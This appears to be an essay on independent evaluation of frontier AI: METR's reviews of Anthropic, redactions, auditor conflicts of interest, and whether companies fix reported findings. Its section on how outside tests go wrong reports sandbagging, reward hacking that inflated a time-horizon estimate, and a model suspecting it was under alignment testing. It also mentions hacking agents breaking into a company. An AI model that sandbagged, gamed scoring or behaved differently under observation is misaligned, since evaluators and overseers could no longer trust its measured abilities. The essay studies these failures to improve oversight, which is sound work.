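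METR was much less impressed in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February account of the risks from automated research, including the risk that AI could speed up AI development so much that people lose track of it. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of the sample and the wording and coarseness of the questions. Earlier METR research had shown that people are bad at answering this kind of question accurately. If Heron's engineers say it makes them "much faster", they may mean that the work feels easier. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it did all of the work.

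This review showed that METR would criticise a company that was giving it access. It did not establish that the risk was high, because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is poor.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

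An auditor hired to verify the public sentence could have passed it, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers would probably have imagined something like 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which is surely right. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and had warned in September against relying on opaque judgement, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework.

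### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR published that review alongside its longest assessment so far. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's staff still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

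They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their main public evidence was an Anthropic version of Epoch AI's benchmark index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

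The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A factor of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as it would have made in about 13 months at its old pace, which would be unremarkable. A factor of 2.9 would mean almost three years' worth.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, though it called this figure substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, this would mean that without AI's help it would be moving at roughly 1.2 times its old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025.

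AP (2026) left out much of this uncertainty when it reported the finding. It said Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the estimate concerned well-specified tasks. AP did report METR's main conclusion, but the evidence behind it was harder to report because Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative.

| Subject | What METR could tell the public | What the public did not get |
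|---|---|---|
| Overall pace | About twice the earlier rate, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times | Key intermediate measures |
| Better training methods | That growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up | Estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning gains from better methods |
| AI's contribution | A tentative 80% of the speed-up | Figures for the separate stages of training |
| Bottlenecks | METR saw none that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year | Details of the possible bottlenecks |
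| Future models | Researchers saw "signs of life" that AI might soon make major contributions on its own | Forecasts |

Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason. If Anthropic has found a cheaper way to train models, publishing how much it gained would help rivals find it, and anyone who wants AI development to slow down should not want that. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how many of them Anthropic would have made if that lead were not at stake.

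Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. The information would have helped show how seriously Anthropic takes safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact, and no redaction to show readers that something was missing. They know about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it.

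### Telling readers that something is missing

METR set out its current policy on redactions on 14 October 2026. METR keeps the right to disclose that a company has removed something and whether any finding depends significantly on the removed material. In November, it put this notice at the top of the report.

Suppose Heron's maker removed three paragraphs from an evaluator's report. Under this policy, the evaluator could write, "The company redacted material from this report, and our conclusion about hacking depends on it." A hospital would then know to treat that conclusion differently from the others. Without the notice, it would probably assume the report included all the evidence.

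Under earlier arrangements, readers learned less about what had been removed. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR mentioned only the redactions it thought highly relevant to the conclusions about risk, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. When METR redacted its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, its staff member Sato had to explain in a forum comment what was missing. The missing material included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances, none of which had affected the conclusions.

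Editing can be harder to detect than redaction. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. It also ran a few of its own tests during 10 business days of access. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text for the system card. METR disclosed all this, but a reader of the card still can't see which words changed.

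The October policy is a clear improvement, but it has limits because METR decides what counts as significant and the company decides what to remove. METR also could not describe some of November's redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

### What is a verdict worth without its evidence?

Suppose companies make 100 safety claims like the ones about Heron, and 80 of them are true. For a reader who has only the companies' word, any given claim has an 80% chance of being true. An evaluator with deep access then examines all 100 claims and publishes only her verdicts, endorsing 72 of the 80 true claims and 6 of the 20 false ones. Of the 78 claims she endorses, 72 are true, so her endorsement raises the chance that a claim is true from 80% to 92%, even though the reader sees none of the evidence.

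A more timid evaluator might endorse the same 72 true claims and 16 of the false ones. Then only 82% of the endorsed claims would be true, which is hardly better than taking the companies' word. The evidence is equally hidden from readers in both cases. The value of an endorsement depends on how often the evaluator would approve a false claim, and readers can judge that only from her record.

METR's record in 2026 is fairly reassuring on this point. It said in May that Anthropic had not supported its conclusion, and in November that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold sooner than its public report suggested. METR's willingness to change its mind is also reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Their surprise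 makes it less likely that they set out to confirm what they already believed.

The main finding, "twice as fast", sounds alarming to people who worry about AI, but it may sound attractive to people who are thinking of buying Anthropic's shares. It also supports Amodei's argument that the industry needs to slow down, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a confession. The finding about the early warning threshold is better evidence of independence, because it is hard to reconcile with something Anthropic had told the public.

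Hiding evidence creates a further problem when experts could reasonably disagree about it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff on the project accepted the factor of about two, which implies that not all did. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it could make only part of its argument publicly and that the full case is stronger, which may be right. But nobody who saw only the public version should be very confident if the people who saw everything were divided.

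A reader may reasonably trust METR's word more than Anthropic's alone, since METR had less reason to mislead and might well have objected if it had disagreed. But she can't check the reasoning for errors or work out how it would apply to OpenAI. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. That is worth doing, but it would leave most of the gap in understanding between evaluators and everyone else.

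Letting a few more people see the evidence could narrow that second gap. A second evaluator with the same access could say whether she interprets it the same way. Mowshowitz would also like the US Congress to see the full report, and backs a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Neither step would require Anthropic to reveal its training methods to its rivals.

### How an outside test can give the wrong answer

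Evaluators who are free to publish everything can still be wrong, and those with deep access may not use it well. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) usefully describes how this happens.

The playbook begins with the test setting. A modern AI agent works through a "harness", the surrounding software that gives it tools, keeps track of what it has done and lets it try again after a mistake. In a poor harness, Heron may forget the first half of a long hacking task before finishing it. The evaluator would then report that Heron can't break into the network, when it might have succeeded with a better harness. OpenAI gives the example of its own GPT-5.5, which did better on long hacking tests when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could still refer to it.

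Scores also depend on how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a test allows. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit on one set of hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. A score obtained under such a limit is a lower bound. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to say so, and to report the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. A low success rate alone may be falsely reassuring. If Heron breaks into a practice network in only 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $100, a break-in costs about $2,000 on average, which many criminals could afford.

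Other mistakes push scores up as well as down:

| Problem | What might happen with Heron | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak harness or small budget | Heron lacks tools or attempts that a real user would have | Too low |
| Refusals | Heron declines questions that it could answer | Too low |
| Sandbagging | Heron recognises the test and deliberately does badly | Too low |
| Reward hacking | Heron exploits a flaw in the scoring | Too high |
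| Contamination | Heron has seen the answers, or finds them online | Too high |
| Broken problems | A file is missing, or the scoring rejects a correct answer | Too low, as a rule |

Some of these effects are large. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task can take a human and still be completed by the model at a set level of reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Without this review, METR would have published a figure about twice as high, despite being honest and independent.

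Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or do badly on purpose, by telling it, in effect, that high scores might lead OpenAI to restrict it. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of these trials its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. This makes the result harder to interpret, because GPT-5.5 may have avoided sandbagging only because it suspected a test. Apollo Research could raise this possibility only because OpenAI had let it read the model's reasoning.

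The right setting also depends on the claim. An evaluator comparing Heron with a rival should give both the same tools and budget, but one measuring the most that Heron can do should give it the best setup she can find, even if no other model gets the same. A fair comparison can therefore be misleading about how dangerous Heron is. For a test of the filters, OpenAI recommends giving testers the same resources as the attacker they have in mind, since too small a budget hides weaknesses and too large a budget can exaggerate them.

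OpenAI is an interested party, and its last piece of advice is convenient for a company whose filters have just failed a test. Most of its other advice is not, because better elicitation makes OpenAI's own models look more dangerous. The playbook also shows how much a good outside test can depend on the company. OpenAI offers evaluators guidance on how to get the most from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its programming agent. An evaluator would be foolish to ignore such help, but if Heron's maker withheld its best methods, she could not easily tell. A commenter on the AI Lab Watch post recalled someone at a lab saying that staff were far better than outsiders at eliciting a model's abilities. The remark is second-hand, but staff who believe it ought to share what they know before anyone relies on an outsider's low score.

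### When the outside test agrees with the company

A high score on a test of a dangerous ability is easier to interpret than a low one, provided the model didn't cheat. If Heron breaks into a network during a test, it has that ability, but a failure could mean either that it lacks the ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough.

Suppose Heron's maker gives it the highest rating for hacking risk, and a government institute then tests it on its own practice network. Heron breaks in on every attempt, with the filters off and nobody defending the network. This would be good evidence of Heron's underlying ability, which the rating describes, but it wouldn't show that a customer could use Heron to break into a well-defended company.

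Anyone who distrusted the rating would then have a second source for it. But the agreement would be little help in judging how far to trust the company's other ratings, because a company has few reasons to exaggerate how dangerous its models are. Readers would learn more from an outside test of a model the company had rated low, run with a strong harness and a large budget. METR's November review came closer to this. Anthropic had called the risk from its July models low, and METR agreed after reading the private version of the report.

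## Whether auditors stay independent when the company chooses and pays them

METR takes no money from Anthropic, so it would have lost no fees by disagreeing about the July models. The White House accord's signatories are due to hire auditors by 31 December. Most of these auditors will depend on the company they audit to choose them, pay them and decide whether to hire them again, so they could lose money by being honest.

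Suppose an auditor discovers that Heron's filters are bad. She gains by giving them a clean report anyway when

q × F > p × L

Here q is the added chance that the auditor loses the client if she is honest, and F is the future fees she would lose. The chance that someone catches a false report is p, and L is what that would cost her in fines, lawsuits and other clients.

Suppose an honest report has a 50% chance (q) of losing the auditor a client worth $5 million (F), and a false report has a 5% chance (p) of being exposed, which would cost her $20 million (L). On average, honesty then costs her $2.5 million and a false report costs her $1 million, so she is $1.5 million better off lying, even though exposure would cost her four times what the client is worth.

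| Arrangement | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of a false report | Which pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company chooses, and nobody re-checks | $2.5 million | $1 million | The false report |
| An outside body assigns auditors at random | $0 | $1 million | Honesty |
| The company chooses, but an outside team re-checks one audit in five | $2.5 million | $4.8 million | Honesty |
| The same re-checks, but exposure costs only $5 million | $2.5 million | $1.2 million | The false report |

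Random assignment works because the auditor's verdict no longer affects whether she gets the next job. It doesn't have to work perfectly, since with these numbers she is better off reporting honestly whenever q is below 0.2. Re-checking raises p, here to 0.24 if a re-check always exposes a false report. The last row shows that this isn't enough if the penalty is small.

The model is crude, because few auditors calculate whether to lie, and many will sincerely give a good client the benefit of the doubt. It also assumes that someone could prove a report false. A verdict that Heron's remaining risk is "acceptable" is hard to prove false, so p is close to zero, and even a small fear of losing the client favours leniency.

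### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested both changes on real auditors. In 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private firm to do the audit. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

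The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one typically cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

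The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
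4. In the second year, the fund paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end, the colleges took measurements at a sample of those factories too, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

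Under the old system, the auditors' reports were often false. They put 7% of factories above the legal limit for particulate air pollution, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors also reported fewer very clean factories than the colleges found, perhaps because writing down a plausible number was cheaper than measuring a low one.

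Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit much more often than the colleges' did.

In Gujarat, some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories in the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones, because the same firm's honesty depended heavily on who had hired it. This is probably the most useful result for AI, where people tend to argue about whether a particular evaluator is trustworthy.

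Factories in the new system also cut their pollution, which was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme cases. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The average effect depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

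Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. If a central fund pays but the factory still chooses the auditor, the factory can shop for a lenient one. Higher pay without re-checks leaves room for bribes. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

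### Would it work for AI?

Auditors under the accord will have the same conflict of interest as auditors in the old Gujarat system. The experiment also suggests that licensing auditors doesn't solve the problem, because those who invented readings were already certified and could lose their certification.

Part of the remedy transfers easily to AI audits. A second team can repeat 1,000 attacks on Heron's filters, much as the engineering colleges rechecked a chimney, if the company has kept the same version. But no instrument measures whether Heron would turn against its operators. Two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions about that from the same evidence, so paying them to agree might only teach each to guess what the other will say.

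Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms, while six companies signed the accord and few organisations can evaluate their models well. If an agency had only three qualified evaluators to assign at random, each would evaluate a given company about one year in three. The company and its evaluators would soon know each other well, even though the company couldn't choose among them.

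The Gujarat auditors' reports also went to a regulator that could act on them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the factories. More truthful reports about AI might change companies' behaviour much less if nobody who reads them has that kind of power.

### What changed after Enron

The formula suggests that a large, famous audit firm should be safer to rely on because it has more to lose, but the partners making the decisions may have different incentives from the firm. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Andersen collapsed in 2002. Enron had paid it about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work, together well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide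 revenue and too little to justify risking the firm. But the partners who handled Enron depended on it far more than the firm did, and they made the decisions.

In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the Act gave the choice to a committee of the company's board and restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to audit clients. It also barred a firm from auditing a company whose finance chief had worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but, as Duflo and colleagues note, Congress didn't adopt this.

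Some evidence suggests that the new board improved audits. It inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but some countries have refused to let its inspectors in. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors open to inspection with those that were not. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. These are indirect measures of quality, and the countries may differ in other ways. Still, the results are what one would expect if inspection made auditors more careful.

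But inspection doesn't remove an auditor's incentive to win future fees. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia on two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) recommends modeling AI evaluation on larger, well-established industries. Financial auditing is an obvious candidate, but auditors became subject to inspection only after a disaster, and the companies they audit still pay them.

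### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

The formula fits the consulting firm Accenture well, because Anthropic pays it directly for embedded evaluation. These fees will be a small part of Accenture's income because the firm is so large, but Enron's fees were also a small part of the income of its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

METR is a harder case because it relies on donations. It discloses that a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and says it refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. Transluce accepts such donations and may also accept payment from developers for evaluations, though it had carried out no paid ones when it last updated its policy.

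Gyges argued in September 2026 that METR is nevertheless "not meaningfully independent". Apart from METR's size and its lack of authority, he has three complaints:

- METR's staff are too close to the people they would be checking. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally count as conflicted.
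- METR refuses companies' cash but accepts free use of their models, which he thinks could be worth millions of dollars.
- Some of METR's money may come indirectly from people with a stake in Anthropic. METR grew out of an organisation funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. A programme at the RAND Corporation, which Coefficient Giving had funded, later gave METR $10 million. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

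The first complaint is the strongest. If accountants have to step aside because of a close friendship, it isn't obvious why AI evaluators shouldn't. The second depends on what METR does with the free access. Using Heron to test Heron doesn't benefit METR, but METR also uses free access for research and engineering, and a company could threaten to withdraw that access. The third is mostly speculation. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that RAND would pass the money to METR, but admits he can't prove it.

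Staff moves and personal ties between AI companies and outside evaluators add to the concern. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Bak-Coleman adds that a METR employee credited in the Frontier Risk Report had recently left OpenAI, one of the four companies it covered, and that the report's conflict-of-interest checklist didn't show this.

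METR told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That addresses the suggestion that the investigator's husband was already on the board, but not how close the couple were to OpenAI before then. METR's general policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to this work. They are right, but a well-suited evaluator can still have a conflict of interest.

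Disclosure has at least let critics find some of these ties. The complaint about social ties quotes METR's own words, and METR was also the source for the job talks that Bak-Coleman criticised. METR has also twice published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports this year, which is some evidence against capture. A reputation for going easy on companies would hurt an evaluator that relies on donations. But METR could lose access by criticising Anthropic, and its work depends on access much as a commercial auditor's depends on fees.

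An evaluator that is independent of the company can still have other interests. METR's stated mission is to provide early warnings so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes. Its donors presumably care about such risks and might prefer an alarming report to a dull one. That could make METR less likely to excuse Anthropic, but someone who thinks the risks are exaggerated has a reason to want a second evaluator with different donors.

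### Friday drinks

An evaluator who starts with no ties to the company may soon form some. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning auditors would come to see things as the company does.

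Chiodo and Edwards also object to Anthropic's right to redact. Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game" on safety. Amodei's proposal rules out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Edwards replies that redactions will be political and commercial decisions. The heavy redactions in METR's October assessment partly support her view, because they also protected Anthropic's commercial lead.

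Chiodo's objection to embedding is hard to combine with his other advice. He wants auditors to spend their time talking to employees, and he thinks an audit team should have an expert for every role on the development team. People with that expertise have mostly worked at AI companies, and people who talk to employees every day tend to get to know them. An auditor could visit for two weeks without getting to know the staff, but OpenAI's staff ignored warnings over almost two months before anyone outside knew about the problem.

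As a compromise, the embedded evaluators could gather the evidence, and off-site colleagues who had never met the company's staff could write the conclusions, or at least review them. This would take more people and expose the company's secrets to more outsiders. It also wouldn't help if the embedded evaluators had stopped asking awkward questions.

### Remedies and their costs

Anthropic (2026) proposed several remedies in June in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which sets out what governments should require of AI developers. It acknowledges the risk of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for whoever will ask the least of them. Its proposals and the main alternatives would change different parts of the incentive:

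| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial ties | The evaluator has no shares or consulting work to protect | Future access, future jobs and friendships | It excludes experienced firms |
| Pooled funding | No company can cut off one evaluator's pay | The company's choice of evaluator | Somebody must collect and distribute the money |
| Assigned evaluators | The verdict doesn't affect who gets the next job | Bribes and friendships | Some evaluators will lack the right skills |
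| Cooling-off periods | Nobody can go straight from judging a company to working there | Other conflicts | Fewer people will become evaluators |
| Inspector of auditors | False reports are more likely to come to light | Lenient judgements that nobody can disprove | Another group needs access to secrets |

A ban on financial ties is the easiest safeguard to write into a contract. Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer, and the AI Evaluator Forum sets similar conditions for embedded evaluators. But a ban on all payments from the developer would make commercial auditing impossible unless someone else paid, and a ban limited to shares and consulting would still let the developer pay the auditor's fee.

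Pooled funding may change very little on its own. Suppose all six signatories pay into a fund, and the fund pays whichever evaluator each company picks. An honest evaluator can still lose $5 million in future fees if Heron's maker picks someone else next year. Pooling helps much more when the company can't choose who receives the money.

Anthropic's framework would require it to engage at least one qualified evaluator and, in most cases, would let it choose which one. Government agencies "could" rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and highly rated ones "could" then be assigned at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Anthropic's shorter summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, mentions standards and funding for evaluators but leaves out assignment. Anthropic deserves credit for raising an idea that would reduce its control, though it stops well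 short of asking for a law that requires random assignment.

Assigning evaluators at random has drawbacks. A biosecurity group might be assigned to a company whose main problem is hacking. An agency could reduce this risk by drawing only from evaluators with the right skills, but for some risks there might be only one. Companies would also want to reject evaluators they didn't trust with their secrets. If they could do so without giving a good reason, they would soon be choosing their evaluators again.

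Cooling-off periods deal with individuals, who may have more to gain than their employers do. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 at a nonprofit and hopes for an $800,000 job at the company she is testing. A two-year wait would greatly weaken that hope's influence on her report. It would also cost her $1.2 million in extra pay if she later got the job, which might deter her from becoming an evaluator. In a field this small, a less burdensome rule would let people with recent ties contribute but not decide. Bak-Coleman cites the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, whose rules let a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

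An inspector would probably cost the least of these options. If the six companies each had two $1 million audits a year and an inspector repeated one in five, the repeats would cost about $2.4 million a year. Finding inspectors from outside the same small circle, and letting them see everything the auditors saw, would be harder than paying for them. The inspector would also need the power to impose serious penalties, as the formula's last row shows.

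If only two of these remedies were possible, the Gujarat results would support assigning evaluators and re-checking their work. Re-checking works for claims that someone can test again, such as how many attacks Heron's filters stop. But a second team may never be able to prove that the first was wrong to judge Heron's remaining risk acceptable, so for that judgement it matters more that Heron's maker didn't choose the evaluator.

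## Whether companies act on what outside evaluators find

Heron's maker can ignore an honest report from an evaluator it neither chose nor pays. Staufer and colleagues point out that audits work only if the evaluations are rigorous and inform decisions.

The best evidence on that second condition comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published in November 2026. They gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They then narrowed these down in two steps:

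1. They selected 211 adverse findings. Each was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own published safety frameworks.
2. They applied criteria for significant risk that they had defined beforehand, and 179 findings met them.

A company's response to a finding counted only if it was specific and proportionate. It had to be a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company had to document it publicly and say explicitly which finding it was responding to. Of the 179 findings, 154 (86%) had no such response.

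This test is hard to pass. If the university group published its finding that 300 of 1,000 new attacks got past Heron's filters, the reply "We retrained the filters after the group's report" would probably pass. "We have retrained the filters" would fail because it doesn't credit the group, and "We are always improving our safeguards" would fail because it doesn't say what changed. A published rebuttal would presumably fail too, even if it were correct, because it isn't a mitigation.

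The researchers also documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

Using the companies' own frameworks to select the findings was a good choice, because a company can't easily dismiss a hazard it has publicly promised to watch for. But the researchers decided which findings qualified, and the companies might have disagreed with some of those decisions.

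### Silence and neglect

Some critics think evaluation rarely leads to safer conduct at all. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* calls its theory of change broken, and 86% looks like strong support for that view. But the figure measures missing documentation, and a company can have several reasons for documenting nothing:

| What Heron's maker did about the finding | Would the study count a response? | What evidence would reveal it |
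|---|---|---|
| Fixed the filters and credited the group | Yes | The company's statement, and a retest to see if the fix works |
| Fixed the filters without saying so | No | A retest, and internal records that mention the group's report |
| Had already found the flaw and was fixing it | No | Internal records from before the report |
| Decided that the finding was wrong | No | Its written reasons, and a second evaluator's attempt to repeat the result |
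| Nothing | No | A retest that still succeeds, and staff who confirm that nobody took up the report |

A retest is the easiest of these to arrange. The group could repeat its 1,000 attacks and add 1,000 new ones of the same kind. If only 10 of the old attacks now succeed but 290 of the new ones do, the company has blocked the specific examples without fixing the weakness. If both numbers have fallen, the filters have improved, but the group still can't tell whether its report was the reason. That may not matter to a hospital that uses Heron, but anyone studying whether external evaluation changes companies' conduct would need dated records or candid interviews with staff to find out.

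Of the 179 findings, 154 had no documented response, but companies may have quietly fixed some of these or reasonably rejected them. If they did so for at least 65 of the 154 (42%), they neglected fewer than half of all the findings. That is plausible but far from certain. The companies could settle much of the question by publishing a list of the findings they fixed or rejected.

There are other reasons to think that 86% overstates neglect. Companies had less than four months to respond to a finding published in August 2026 before the study appeared. Some findings may also never have reached anyone who could act on them, and a company can hardly be blamed for not responding to those. Publishing a paper doesn't ensure that the engineers responsible hear about it, and Longpre and Appel (2025) say in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers don't report the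 flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem.

The figure could also overstate how well companies respond. A documented fix counts as a response whether or not it works. Outsiders often can't check, because companies frequently update their systems without giving third parties access to reassess the risk, as Brundage and colleagues found. Some of the 25 findings with a documented response may therefore describe problems that still exist.

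The Belfer Center researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence of companies responding consistently in ways that others can attribute and verify. That conclusion is justified, and it is a fair criticism of the companies, which could easily have published evidence of any fixes they made.

### Do companies act on their own findings?

There seems to be no comparable count of internal findings to show whether companies are better at acting on what their own staff find. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68%, or roughly 350, were internal. The public therefore hears about a good deal of internal testing, but a list of tests doesn't show which faults were found or when each was fixed.

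If Heron's staff found 200 faults in a year and fixed 190 of them before release, outsiders would see almost none of that work. They would see just as little if the staff fixed only 20. OpenAI let its hacking test continue after the June alarm, and the public learned of this because the agents went on to break into another company. Without the break-in, the decision might have stayed internal.

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, has the same difficulty. It relies on public documents and says it probably underestimates what companies do. It also warns that a company can acknowledge a risk without having done anything effective about it. It suggests surveys and interviews to uncover practices that companies don't publish, and incident reports or enforcement actions as independent evidence. These methods would also be useful for studying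 AI developers.

Nobody outside the companies knows how promptly they fix the problems they find internally, so it would be a mistake to compare the 86% with an assumed record of prompt repair. Likewise, if the accord's signatories ignored nine in ten of the findings from audits they commissioned, a study like the Belfer Center's could not detect it unless somebody published those findings.

### Findings that led to repairs

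Some outside findings have changed AI products. In July 2025, OpenAI worked with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. Its experts first thought attackers couldn't exploit them, but further work showed that they could. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

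A longer collaboration began that May, when the UK's AI Security Institute started to test OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards and models with some protections removed. The institute repeatedly attacked the safeguards and OpenAI strengthened them between attacks, with meetings about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. This work produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response to some of them, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its rules, or retrained the systems that look for dangerous requests. According to OpenAI, the institute judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger.

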